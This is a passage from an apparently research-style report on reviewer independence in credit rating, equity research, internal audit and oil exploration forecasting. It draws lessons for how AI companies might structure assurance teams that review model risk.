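Kempf warns that banning all moves to banks could make analysts less accurate by removing a reason to work hard. A narrower ban would cover only moves to clients whose deals the analyst had recently rated. For AI evaluators, even a narrow ban might cover much of the job market, because there are few leading developers and an evaluator may have reviewed several of them.

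The benefit that Kempf found may also be weaker in AI safety. A bank can tell which analysts are accurate because later corrections and losses reveal their errors, but an AI company rarely learns whether an estimate of catastrophic risk was right. The company can tell who writes well and understands the models, but it can also tell who causes trouble, which may be easier to observe than accuracy.

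### Optimistic and pessimistic analysts

Some analysts are consistently more generous than others, even when no client has offered them anything. *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?* (Fracassi, Petry and Tate, 2016) compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company at the same time. In a 2013 draft, Fracassi and colleagues attributed 30% of the variation in these ratings to the analysts' identities. The committees that vote on ratings evidently do not cancel out the lead analyst's outlook.

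Optimistic analysts also made borrowing cheaper for the companies they rated, but investors tended to demand higher interest from those companies later, apparently because they had trusted the ratings too much at first. The effect was strongest for companies that outsiders found hard to understand, which is discouraging for anyone who must rely on reviews of an AI company's confidential tests.

Fracassi and colleagues also found that analysts became more optimistic and less accurate the longer they covered a company. Duflo and colleagues argued for long appointments after the Gujarat experiment. This finding complicates their argument, because an AI evaluator may grow closer to a company while learning its business. One solution would be to stagger appointments so that an experienced reviewer always works with someone new.

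### Rules that separate analysts from sales

Regulators have tried to protect rating analysts without changing who pays the agency. In the United States, Rule 17g-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits an agency from issuing a rating if someone who helped to determine it also discussed or negotiated the fee. Under paragraph (c)(8), which the SEC adopted in 2014, people who determine ratings or develop the rating methods also may not take part in selling the agency's services or be influenced by sales considerations.

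The European Union has had similar rules since 2009. Analysts may not take part in fee negotiations, and their pay may not depend on how much revenue the agency earns from the issuers it rates. Lead analysts must also rotate, normally covering the same issuer for only four years and then waiting two years before covering it again.

These rules address pay, career incentives and contact with clients, but issuers still choose their agency, and analysts who never see the fees can still guess which banks are the agency's largest clients. The rules also need enforcement. In 2022, S&P paid $20 million to settle SEC charges that its sales staff had pressured analysts.

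The effect of the separation rules is hard to isolate. Each applied to nearly all the large agencies at once, which left few unregulated agencies for comparison. The American sales rule was also part of the response to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a broad reform of financial regulation that increased agencies' legal liability and disclosure duties as well. As ProMarket explains, agencies had to disclose the names of analysts who left to work for companies they had covered. The studies by Efing and Hau and by Kempf mostly cover years before these reforms, so they are evidence of the problem but provide little evidence on whether the reforms reduced it.

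Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) studied the combined effect of the Dodd-Frank Act's provisions on corporate bond ratings and found no evidence that the ratings became more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. The researchers think agencies became more protective of their reputations. An agency that expects blame only for missing a default has a reason to lower all its ratings, even if its analysts have learned nothing new.

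An AI company could reduce dangerous releases by making its reviewers afraid of mistakes, without making them better at distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones. To find out whether the reviewers' judgment had improved, the company would have to count needless delays as well as dangerous releases.

Congress also considered taking away the issuer's choice of agency. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to structured deals, as the researchers in Gujarat later assigned auditors to plants. The final Act required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it.

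### The 2003 settlement with investment banks

The closest test of separation inside a company comes from stock analysts, who publish advice on whether to buy or sell a company's shares. Many work for investment banks, which also earn fees by helping the same companies sell shares or merge. In the early 2000s New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated the bank Merrill Lynch. *Equity Research Departments' Internal Review Policies and Analysts' Information Production* (Piorkowski, 2024) reports that the investigation found analysts' private comments did not match their public ones, especially for the bank's clients.

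Ten banks settled with regulators in April 2003, and two more joined in 2004. The first ten agreed to pay $875 million in penalties and surrendered profits. The SEC's fact sheet also lists changes to how they would run their research departments:

- Research and investment banking would have separate premises, reporting lines, budgets and legal staff.
- Bankers could not evaluate analysts, influence their pay or decide which companies they covered. Analysts' pay could not depend on banking revenue and had to depend significantly on the quality and accuracy of their research.
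- Analysts could not help to win banking business, and the banks had to prevent improper communication between the two departments.
- Each bank would publish its analysts' forecasts every quarter, provide customers with research from at least three independent firms for five years, and pay for an outside monitor to check that it was following the rules.

Of the six features of independence, the settlement changed whom analysts reported to and who controlled their pay, but they still worked for a bank that profited from pleasing the companies they covered. An AI company could adopt a similar arrangement without hiring anyone from outside, by taking control of its risk assessors' budget, pay and promotions away from the executives who launch models.

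Other investment banks were not part of the settlement but had to follow new industry rules with the same aim. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compares the two groups, using recommendations from 1998 to 2009. It measures each analyst's recommendation against the median for the same stock to see whether analysts were more optimistic about their own bank's clients.

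Before the settlement, analysts at both groups of banks favoured their banks' clients. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the twelve settling banks and disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks, where analysts continued to recommend buying clients' shares more often, and selling them less often, than analysts without a banking relationship did.

The remaining bias at the settling banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and their replacements showed none. Larocque suggests that the banks had changed their culture, hiring or training. An AI company that separates its risk assessors from its launch teams might also not see the full benefit until new staff arrive.

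The comparison does not show that separation alone removed the bias. The twelve banks had also paid large fines and faced years of scrutiny, and Larocque and colleagues attribute the improvement to banks expecting to lose more if they published biased research. The industry rules also required separation but had little effect on large banks that had not been punished, so separation may work only when people expect someone to enforce it.

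Other evaluations are less clear. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, found that analysts' average optimism about company earnings fell after the settlement, but by similar amounts for all analysts. This suggests a cause beyond the twelve banks, such as wider reforms or the end of the technology boom. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2015) compared recommendations around mergers by analysts in the United States and other countries. For the 180-day period around a merger announcement, optimism among analysts whose banks had a relationship with the company fell more in the United States than elsewhere, but the results for the 90 days before the announcement were mixed.

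Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that recommendations were less biased after the reforms but also less informative overall. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Analysts no longer favoured clients when giving optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to give clients pessimistic ones.

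The departure of good analysts may be one reason for the loss of information. Research published by the Cato Institute found that 31.1% of the star analysts who left investment banks' research departments after the reforms went to hedge funds, private equity or venture capital firms, compared with 24.1% before. Star analysts were more likely to leave if the industry they covered generated a lot of banking revenue. AI companies would similarly risk losing good risk assessors if they barred them from owning shares and did not replace the lost pay.

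### Review committees inside the banks

The settlement also required each bank to set up something close to an assurance team. A committee of research managers, and sometimes senior analysts, had to review every change in a recommendation and every material change in a target price, which is an analyst's forecast of a share's future price. Bankers could not sit on the committee. The committee had to finish its review before the bank published the report, where practical.

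The settlement did not define "material". UBS set the threshold at 10%, so its analysts needed approval to raise a target price by 12% but not by 9%. Piorkowski compared target prices from 2000 to 2002 with those from 2004 to 2006. After the rule began, UBS analysts made 23% fewer changes above 10% and 76% more changes below it than expected from the behavior of analysts at the other settling banks.

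Analysts could evade a review by splitting one large change into two, since two successive increases of 9% raise a target price by almost 19%. A former analyst told Piorkowski of sometimes reconsidering a target price to avoid the delay of meeting the committee. Similar gaps in the data just above 10% suggested that Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers used the same threshold. At these three banks, reviews made analysts take about 40% longer to publish after an earnings announcement.

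Reviewed target prices were no less optimistic than unreviewed ones, and no more accurate. Target prices at all the settling banks became less optimistic after 2003. Something in the reforms or the market may have contributed to this, but Piorkowski found little evidence that the committees did. The exception was weak evidence that analysts' earnings forecasts were less optimistic when they accompanied a reviewed target price.

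This result calls for caution because only UBS had published its threshold, and the banks that seemed to have none may also have reviewed large changes. UBS analysts had also been changing their target prices unusually often in 2001, before the committees existed. But the study seriously challenges any proposal for an assurance team, because the committees it examines were almost exactly that. They were independent of the bankers, but their members managed the analysts or worked alongside them, and the banks had reason not to slow down research that brought in business. Some people at the banks regarded the reviews as a formality.

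If an AI company reviewed only large increases in capability, its staff could evade review in the same way, by releasing several small updates that add up to a much more capable model. Reviewing a random sample of the small updates, as the back-checks in Gujarat did with pollution readings, would make this harder. So would measuring each change from the last reviewed version.

### The end of the settlement

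On 5 December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, as it announced in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A court has since approved the change. The banks now follow Rule 2241, an industry-wide rule from FINRA, which regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision.

Rule 2241 keeps much of the separation between bankers and analysts. Bankers still may not supervise analysts, influence their pay or see draft research, and analysts may not solicit banking business. The main difference is that each bank may now decide how to manage everyday contact between the two groups, as long as it maintains effective barriers. The settlement often required a lawyer or compliance officer to chaperone their conversations, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025).

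Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, objected in *The Wall Street Journal* that the change might corrupt analysts again. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, disagreed in *Time to Move On*, pointing out that the settlement covered only a few banks, while FINRA's rules cover more than 250 other firms. He added that in 2014 analysts at banks inside and outside the settlement broke the rules while competing for the same share offering. The settlement therefore did not prevent all misconduct, but one case is not enough to tell whether it made misconduct less common.

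Larocque found that the earlier industry rules failed to remove the bias at large banks outside the settlement, which is a reason for concern. But those results end in 2009, before FINRA adopted the present rule in 2015. The end of the settlement gives researchers a better test of separation than its beginning did, because in 2003 the banks received large fines and new barriers at the same time. Now the chaperones can be removed without any change in fines, so if analysts again begin to favour their banks' clients, weaker separation will be a more likely cause.

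## Internal auditors: experiments, company records and surveys

Unlike credit rating and stock analysts, internal auditors judge their own employer, as an AI company's assurance team would, and the people they examine often rank above them. To protect auditors, the profession relies mainly on having the head of internal audit report to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts and auditors. This should make it harder for managers to bury bad news. But experiments with working auditors suggest that this reporting line offers less protection than the profession assumes and can even backfire. Auditors' hopes for their next job seem to matter more than the reporting line.

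### How companies set up internal audit

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's worldwide rules, took effect in January 2025. Under the standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, approves the department's budget, and meets the head without executives present. The auditors should have unrestricted access to the company's records, staff and premises, which is more than METR or Transluce has at the AI companies. If managers press auditors to suppress or change a finding, this may count as impairing the department's independence, and the head must report it to the board.

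The head of internal audit usually also reports to someone in management on administrative matters, preferably the chief executive. Senior management handles the head's pay and performance review, and the board only provides "input". The standards warn against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of managers they have audited, or on the number of problems they find. The standards also warn that investments can create a conflict of interest. But their examples of risky pay don't include bonuses tied to the whole company's profits or share price, which would probably be the greater temptation at an AI company.

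The standards also try to stop auditors from examining their own recent work. For example, if the head of internal audit temporarily runs another part of the company, an independent third party must review that part during that time and for a year afterward. This rule does not address conflicts of interest from an auditor's next job.

A company can drop some of these protections if the head of internal audit, the board and senior management agree that they are unnecessary. The head only has to document the reasons and what will compensate for their absence. A head who disagrees can record that the department does not meet the standards, but refusing may be hard because the executives who want the exemption also influence the head's pay.

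### Reporting to the audit committee

The usual argument for reporting to the audit committee is that managers may be responsible for the problem an auditor finds and can punish the auditor for reporting it. Independent directors have less reason to hide the problem. After accounting scandals at several large American companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules gave audit committees much more authority over internal audit.

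In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested whether internal auditors give franker warnings to the audit committee than to management. They asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud in a case, varying how high the risk was and whether the auditors would report to management or to the committee. If the usual argument is right, those who reported to the committee should have felt safer and given higher ratings when the risk was high.

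Auditors who reported to the audit committee gave lower risk ratings than those who reported to management. They also felt more personally threatened by the prospect of reporting a high risk. Norman and colleagues concluded that this fear led the auditors to lower their ratings, and that the audit committee can threaten an auditor's independence.

One plausible reason is that the two audiences would react differently. A manager who hears of a high fraud risk may deal with it quietly, while directors may demand an investigation and ask why the auditors didn't find the problem sooner. The managers would also learn who had alarmed the board, and they would still influence the auditors' pay and workload. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser who expects a stronger reaction than they want has a reason to understate the danger.

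The evidence that the reporting line changed the ratings is stronger than the evidence that fear was the cause, because the researchers chose whom each auditor reported to but could only ask how threatened the auditors felt. The auditors were judging a written case, with no real job at risk and no history with the committee. A real committee that had stood by its auditors might have frightened them less.

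The experiment also tested whether it helps to break a fraud assessment into parts and judge each one separately. This did not have the expected benefits, or the effects seen in earlier work with external auditors. AI safety cases often break a risk down in the same way, which can make the reasoning easier to check, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it would make a frightened author more candid.

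Two other experiments found that a stronger audit committee made no detectable difference. *The Effects of Disclosure Type and Audit Committee Expertise* (Norman, Rose and Suh, 2011) asked 73 heads of internal audit and their deputies how much of an error in a company's lease debts they would make management correct. The participants thought a committee with more financial expertise had more power over management, but they did not demand larger corrections when it supported them. They were also more willing to accept the error in a footnote than on the balance sheet. An assurance team might likewise insist on correcting the headline estimate in a safety case but accept a similar error in an appendix.

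*Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (De Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam, 2009) surveyed 117 certified internal auditors in Australia. The auditors read about a fictional construction company where internal audit staff had discovered a serious failure in the risk procedures. The head of internal audit could report the failure to the audit committee, as company policy required, or fix it quietly. The researchers varied how strong the committee was and how closely it worked with internal audit. They also varied whether the head of internal audit had only checked the company's risk management or had helped to run it, for example by deciding how to respond to risks.

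The auditors rated how likely Tim was to report the failure on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Average rating | Tim only checked risk management | Tim also helped to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger audit committee | 7.11 | 5.32 |
| Weaker audit committee | 7.30 | 5.06 |

Helping to run risk management lowered the rating by about two points, or nearly one standard deviation. The committee's strength had almost no effect. De Zwaan and colleagues asked what Tim would do because people may be more honest about a stranger than about themselves. The results therefore show what auditors expect of one another, and only indirectly how they behave.

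This is a warning for assurance teams that help design safeguards and later review them. A reviewer who chose a safeguard has to admit their own mistake to report that it failed, even if their pay and reporting line are independent of the launch.

Some of the earlier support for reporting to the audit committee came from studies of how people perceived internal audit. James (2003), for example, found that bank loan officers saw less protection against fraudulent accounts when internal auditors reported to management than when they reported only to the committee. Lenders might reasonably prefer the second arrangement, but this does not show what auditors will tell the committee.

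### Auditors who expect to become managers

Many companies use internal audit as a training ground. Promising employees spend a few years there, learn how the different departments work, and then move into management. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2010) surveyed internal auditors at Fortune 1000 companies, the thousand largest in the United States by revenue, and 65% said their company did this. The practice makes internal audit more attractive to good candidates, but it also means auditors may soon work for the people they are examining.

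Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, asked 74 internal auditors to judge an aggressive revenue accounting policy that management wanted to use. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with management. Giving the board's audit committee more control over these promotions made the auditors even less objective.

Koonce (2013), in *Discussion of 'Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised'*, examined whether the experiment reflected how companies work and whether an experiment was the right method. A short case cannot reproduce years of working beside the same managers. But ambitious people may choose audit departments that lead to management, so a researcher who only compared departments in real companies could not tell whether a difference came from the career path or from the kind of people who chose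 it.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) tested both features together in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground and reporting lines*. They asked 79 internal auditors from the gambling industry to assess the risks of a large investment that management favoured and the audit committee did not. When internal audit was a route into management, auditors who reported to management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the committee did. The ratings did not differ significantly by reporting line when internal audit was a separate career.

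Auditors on the route into management also gave the investment more favourable recommendations. But auditors on every career path tended to make more favourable recommendations when reporting to the audit committee than when reporting to management. The researchers had not expected this result, which resembles that of Norman and colleagues.

In another experiment, internal auditors whom a company was preparing for management were less likely than other auditors to say they would report a fraud they had discovered, though they felt just as strongly that they had a duty to report it. This suggests that they knew what they ought to do and were protecting their career prospects, so the error was probably closer to deliberate misreporting than to motivated optimism.

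In *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020), experienced internal auditors in the United States and India assessed the risk of fraud and the risk that a company's controls would fail. Career auditors and future managers did not give significantly different ratings, and the effect of career path did not depend on whether the auditors reported to the chair of the audit committee or the chief financial officer.

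| Experiment | Effect of reporting to the audit committee, or of a stronger committee | Effect of expecting a job in management |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Lower fraud-risk ratings | Not tested |
| Norman, Rose and Suh | None detected | Not tested |
| De Zwaan and colleagues | None detected | Not tested |
| Rose and colleagues | More support for management's policy | More support for management's policy |
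| Hoos and colleagues | Ratings further from management's wishes, but only among future managers; more favourable recommendations | More favourable recommendations |
| Chacko | No sign that it helped career auditors more than future managers | None detected |

None of these experiments found that closer ties to the audit committee made auditors more candid in general, and three found that closer ties made them less candid on at least one measure. The evidence on careers is more consistent, although Chacko's result conflicts with it.

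Several of these experiments were too small to rule out moderate effects. An experiment that splits 80 auditors evenly between two reporting lines has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.6 standard deviations. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another, as Hoos and colleagues did, takes an even larger sample. The null results therefore don't show that the reporting line is irrelevant.

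### Bonuses and shares

Internal auditors often have a financial stake in the company they examine. DeZoort, Houston and Reisch (2000) found that incentive pay was common among American internal auditors and typically depended on the performance of the company, the audit department or the individual. Dickins and O'Reilly (2009) found that 89% of the heads of internal audit who answered their survey received stock-based pay or a bonus based on the company's operating results.

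Schneider (2003) tested whether incentive pay and share ownership affect what internal auditors report. Auditors whose incentive pay was tied to the share price were more likely to leave a violation of accounting rules unreported than those with fixed pay or a bonus tied to earnings. Owning shares had no detectable effect. These results are hard to reconcile, because a shareholder also gains when the share price rises.

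A later experiment tested whether internal auditors would carry out extra checks that might reduce the company's reported earnings. Its method hid each person's answer from the researcher, so that people could admit to bad behaviour. Many auditors were reluctant to do the extra checks, but neither incentive pay nor share ownership made a detectable difference. The method adds random error, which makes a real difference harder to find.

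Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for dishonesty*, paid internal auditors real money and could check whether their reports were true. At two conferences in Germany, 95 auditors had three minutes to find the ten wrong answers in a list of 30 sums. Each then received another person's work and a sheet of correct answers, and reported that person's score. For 50 of the auditors, these reports determined everyone's pay. The auditors did this three times under different pay schemes:

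- **Individual pay:** Each person's pay depended on their own score. The average reported score was 6.07 points, and the average true score was 5.96.
- **Competition:** Only the higher scorer in each pair was paid for points. On average, auditors reported their rival's score as 22% lower than it was.
- **Team pay:** Two people shared the pay for their combined score. On average, auditors reported their partner's score as 16% higher than it was. Eleven reported a perfect score, although only two of the people they were scoring had achieved one.

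Most auditors were honest under each scheme, and 29 of the 50 reported the truth all three times. A minority produced nearly all the error. The auditors knew that nobody would punish them for a false report. They also had the correct answers in front of them, which left little room for self-deception. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pay can induce some auditors to lie, but much weaker evidence about motivated optimism, which is the more likely error when a risk estimate depends on judgement.

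The team scheme resembles paying an assurance team a bonus that depends on the success of the product it reviews. The competitive scheme shows that the opposite arrangement is no safer. If an AI company rewarded reviewers for finding more faults than the authors had admitted, some reviewers might exaggerate the risk.

Balafoutas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Omar and Stewart (2015), in which bonuses based on company performance made internal auditors less objective, but bonuses based on individual performance did not. In contrast, FM magazine's *Internal auditors' job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* reports a survey by the accounting professor Venkataraman Iyer in which auditors with profit-based pay were more willing to suggest reducing the stated value of a company's assets, which lowers its profit. But Iyer did not assign the pay, and companies may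 offer profit-based pay to their more senior or more confident auditors.

These studies give better support for removing bonuses tied to the company's performance than for banning share ownership. But none of them tested holdings as large as those at AI companies, where shares may make up most of an employee's wealth. An auditor who owns a few thousand dollars of stock in a large manufacturer may hardly think about it.

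### Company records on independence and competence

Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009) gave each company's internal audit department a single quality score based on several features, including its staff's experience and training and its reporting line. Companies with higher scores showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The researchers could not observe manipulation directly, so they looked for clues such as unusual accounting adjustments and profits that only just met analysts' forecasts. Ege (2015) found that companies with better internal audit departments were also less likely to have a case of management misconduct, after allowing for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

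A single score cannot show whether independence, competence or both produced these results. Abbott and colleagues (2016) separated the two in a study of 189 Fortune 1000 companies. Each was associated with better financial reporting only when the internal auditors had both.

This makes sense because an auditor has to find a problem before deciding whether to report it. Suppose that competent auditors find 80% of serious problems and weak ones find 20%, and that a reform raises the share of discovered problems that auditors report from 50% to 90%. The share of all serious problems that reach the board then rises from 40% to 72% with competent auditors, but only from 10% to 18% with weak ones, so the reform is four times as valuable when the auditors are competent. An AI company that gave its assurance team full independence but staffed it with people who could not follow the tests would gain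 very little.

The main difficulty with these studies is that nobody assigned good audit departments to companies at random. An honest chief executive may both hire strong auditors and publish honest accounts, and the accounts might have been just as honest without the auditors. Researchers can allow for a company's size or the make-up of its board, but can't easily measure its leaders' honesty. A scandal may also lead a company to strengthen its audit department, which would make good auditing look less effective than it is.

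Company records support the experiments on careers. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) found that companies that used internal audit as a training ground tended to have lower-quality financial reporting. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) found that external auditors charged such companies higher fees, apparently because they considered the internal auditors less objective and relied less on their work. These companies may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, and the experiments took place in an artificial setting. Because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either would be alone.

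### Pressure to change findings

Some managers try to change a finding after the auditors have reached it. Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of the accounting firm Deloitte surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America, according to FM magazine's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015). The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) gives the main results:

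- Nearly 55% said that someone had directed them to omit or modify an important finding at least once.
- 49% said that someone had directed them not to do audit work in a high-risk area.
- Nearly 32% said that someone had directed them to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person.

The pressure ranged from cuts in staff and budgets to threats of dismissal, and even physical threats.

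These figures show that such pressure is common, but not how often it succeeds. "At least once" could mean a single incident in a long career, and some auditors may have refused. "Modify" might also cover a fair request to correct a mistake. Auditors who had been pressured may have been more willing to answer the survey, which would make the figures too high. But auditors who had given in may have been reluctant to admit it.

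The second result matters as much as the first because telling auditors to stay away from a high-risk area leaves no suppressed finding for anyone to discover later. An AI company's leaders could similarly keep an assurance team away from high-risk areas by filling its schedule with minor releases. To prevent this, the team or the board would need the right to decide what the team reviews.

Auditors may also compromise without being told to. Roussy (2013) interviewed 42 internal auditors in Canada and described their position as "grey independence". One auditor said they would take risks for anything that might improve the organisation, and "too bad for independence". That attitude may produce useful advice, but it also makes the auditor part of the team.

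Rittenberg and Miller advise heads of internal audit to build strong relationships with the audit committee. The experiments suggest that a strong committee will not be enough if auditors fear its reaction. A board could reduce that fear by having every risk estimate sent to it routinely. An assurance team would then not have to raise an alarm to show the directors a high estimate.

### Which features of independence matter

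Of the six features of independence, protecting the reviewer's career has the strongest support in the evidence from internal audit. An AI company could give its assurance team senior posts of its own, so that good reviewers could be promoted without joining a launch team. It could also bar reviewers from joining teams they had recently reviewed. Kempf's study of Moody's is a reason to leave other job moves open, since the prospect of a good job elsewhere can make people work more carefully.

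Support for making a reviewer's pay independent of the company's success is weaker. The reporting line has the least support as a remedy on its own, though it is the feature the profession relies on most. It may still help where reviewers' careers depend on management, as Hoos and colleagues found, but a company that can change the career path should do that first.

These studies provide less evidence about the effect of who chooses the reviewer. Threats of dismissal are a good reason to let the board appoint and remove the head of an assurance team, but none of the experiments varied that power separately. Nor did they test the effects of letting a reviewer's estimate replace the author's, or of letting a reviewer publish without the company's consent. Internal auditors seldom have either power.

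## Oil and gas exploration: forecasts compared with drilling results

Some oil companies let an internal assurance team set the final estimate for a prospect, a place where geologists think there may be oil or gas. Drilling later shows how good the estimates were, which makes oil exploration a better test of review than auditing. Records show that companies have overestimated the size of their discoveries for decades. A few companies with assurance teams made much better estimates, but they made other changes at the same time.

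### What geologists estimate before drilling

Before a company pays for a well, a project team of geologists and engineers estimates the chance of success, which usually means the chance of finding oil or gas that will flow into the well. The team also estimates how much oil or gas the company could recover if the well succeeds.

*A Process for Evaluating Exploration Prospects* (Otis and Schneidermann, 1997) describes how Chevron estimates a prospect's chance of success from four conditions. There must be a source rock that produced oil or gas, a reservoir rock that can hold it, and a trap that stops it from escaping, and the timing must have allowed the oil or gas to reach the trap. Geologists give each condition a probability and multiply the four. If each has a probability of 75%, the chance of success is about 32%.

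The people who make these estimates usually want the well drilled. Their prospect competes with others for the company's drilling budget, and a larger forecast makes it more attractive. In *A review of exploration activity and results 2015-2017 on the NCS*, Veding, a statistician at Norway's petroleum regulator, asks whether poor forecasts come from natural optimism, a wish to meet management's expectations or competition inside companies. In *Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes in Mexico in 2018–2022*, Milkov (2022) reports many anecdotes but no published proof that companies encourage explorers to "sell" their prospects to management.

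### How to read a percentile range

Suppose a team forecasts that a well, if successful, has a 90% chance of finding at least 20 million barrels (the P90), a 50% chance of at least 60 million (the P50) and a 10% chance of at least 180 million (the P10). Some papers swap the P90 and P10 labels. The amount found in successful wells should fall between the low and high figures 80% of the time.

The mean of this forecast is about 87 million barrels, well above the P50 because a few very large finds would pull up the average. Only about a third of discoveries should exceed the mean. If the chance of success is 30%, the expected volume before drilling is 30% of 87 million, or 26 million barrels.

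A single discovery is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. A find of 15 million barrels would fall below the P90, but even with good forecasts, one find in ten should. A look-back therefore compares many discoveries with their forecast ranges. If too many fall outside their ranges on both sides, the forecasters were overconfident and made the ranges too narrow. If far more fall below than above, the forecasters were also too optimistic.

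*Recommended practices in exploration assurance* (Bond, Citron and Weaver, 2022) uses a finer version of this test. It divides each forecast into five parts that should each contain 20% of the discoveries. Across fourteen studies of exploration worldwide, covering the mid-1980s to 2015, far more than 20% of discoveries fell into the lowest part.

### The Norwegian look-backs

The best public record comes from Norway, where companies must report their forecasts and results to the regulator. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* begins with a 1997 study that compared discoveries with the forecasts in companies' licence applications. The forecasts were too high by an average factor of 2.2, and only two in ten discoveries fell within the forecast range.

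Companies might have exaggerated their forecasts to win licences, so the regulator next examined forecasts made just before drilling, when the companies already held the licences. The average overstatement was 2.5 for 195 exploration wells drilled from 1990 to 1997, and 2.5 again for 1998 to 2007. These were different sets of wells, but the results suggest that the wish to win a licence was not the main cause of the overstatement.

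For 2007 to 2016, the average overstatement was 1.4 for oil and 2.1 for gas. This may be an improvement, but the regulator warns against a direct comparison. The new study counted each drilling target separately, whereas the earlier ones counted wells, and one well can have several targets.

| 2007 to 2016 | Below the range | Within the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| What good forecasts would give | 10% | 80% | 10% |
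| Oil discoveries | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Gas discoveries | 37% | 47% | 16% |

The gas forecasts were overconfident, because too many discoveries fell both above and below the forecast range. They were also optimistic, because more than twice as many discoveries fell below the range as above it. For oil, six times as many fell below as above. Wider ranges would have corrected the overconfidence, but correcting the optimism also required lowering the forecasts.

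Newer figures are worse. GEO ExPro's *Using AI to Estimate Hydrocarbon Prospect Size* reports Veding's results for 33 wells drilled from 2015 to 2017. Only two found more than the company had forecast. If each well had a one-in-three chance of exceeding its forecast, as in the example above, the chance of two or fewer doing so would be about 1 in 4,300. Veding's own slides describe the forecasts as very consistent and "very optimistic".

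The regulator, now called the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, has published companies' forecasts and results for individual wells since 2021, as it announced in *More well data becomes available*. The exploration chapter of its 2026 resource report has no new comparison of forecasts with results.

The Norwegian data probably understate how far the companies' forecasts exceeded the drilling results. Since 1998, operators have reported each forecast together with the result, about six months after drilling, so a company that wanted to look accurate could lower its forecast once it knew the result.

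### Forecasts of production

After companies find an oil field, they also overestimate how much it will produce. *Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020) uses confidential forecasts that companies made when they decided to develop Norwegian oil fields between 1995 and 2017. These forecasts are separate from the proved reserves that companies report to investors, which Shell overstated. In 27 of the 32 fields with enough data, production over the first four years was below the central forecast. Production fell within the forecast range in only 10 fields, when it should have done so in about 26.

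The forecasts improved until about 2008, then worsened until they were as optimistic as they had been in the mid-1990s. Over the same period, companies adopted far more sophisticated ways to model uncertainty, but these evidently did not remove the bias.

Bratvold and colleagues also found that forecasts were more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, when a project needs a higher forecast to look profitable. They suggest that some of the exaggeration was deliberate. The price of oil changes the forecast a team needs to win approval but not the amount of oil in the ground, so this comparison comes close to changing the team's stake while keeping the evidence the same.

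However, the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The link was weak within the same year and strong only with a three-year lag. The researchers tried four lags and compared the price with a smoothed trend, and two slowly changing series can easily seem related by chance. Honest teams could also produce this pattern, because when prices are low, only fields with very high forecasts win approval, and those forecasts are more likely to be too high.

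### Chances of success that were too low

The Norwegian regulator found that companies understated the chance of success, and Milkov found the same in Mexico and in earlier studies of Norway and the Netherlands. Explorers therefore don't simply exaggerate whatever makes their prospects attractive, since they would then overstate the chance of success as well as the volume.

| Wells | Average forecast chance of success | Actual success rate | Volume found, as a share of the total expected |
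|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1990–2002 | 29% | 45% | 55% |
| Netherlands, 2005–2018 | 53% | 64% | 70% |
| Mexico, 2019–2021 | 35% | 58% | 89% |

The last column multiplies each forecast volume by its chance of success, so an understated chance partly offsets an overstated volume. The individual forecasts for Mexico were poor, although the total looks good. Most discoveries there were more than twice or less than half the forecast size, and after the first 53 wells companies had found only 49% of what they expected. Four large discoveries near the end brought the total close to the forecast.

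The optimizer's curse does not explain why the estimated chances of success were too low either, since choosing the most attractive prospects should favor those whose chances were overestimated. It may help explain why the errors in chance and size differ. In Mexico, the prospects companies drilled had an average estimated chance of 34%, barely above the 33% for all the prospects they assessed. But the drilled prospects had much larger estimated volumes, at 234 million barrels compared with 186 million offshore, and 82 million compared with 45 million on land. Companies apparently selected prospects for size, so the optimizer's curse would have mainly affected the size estimates.

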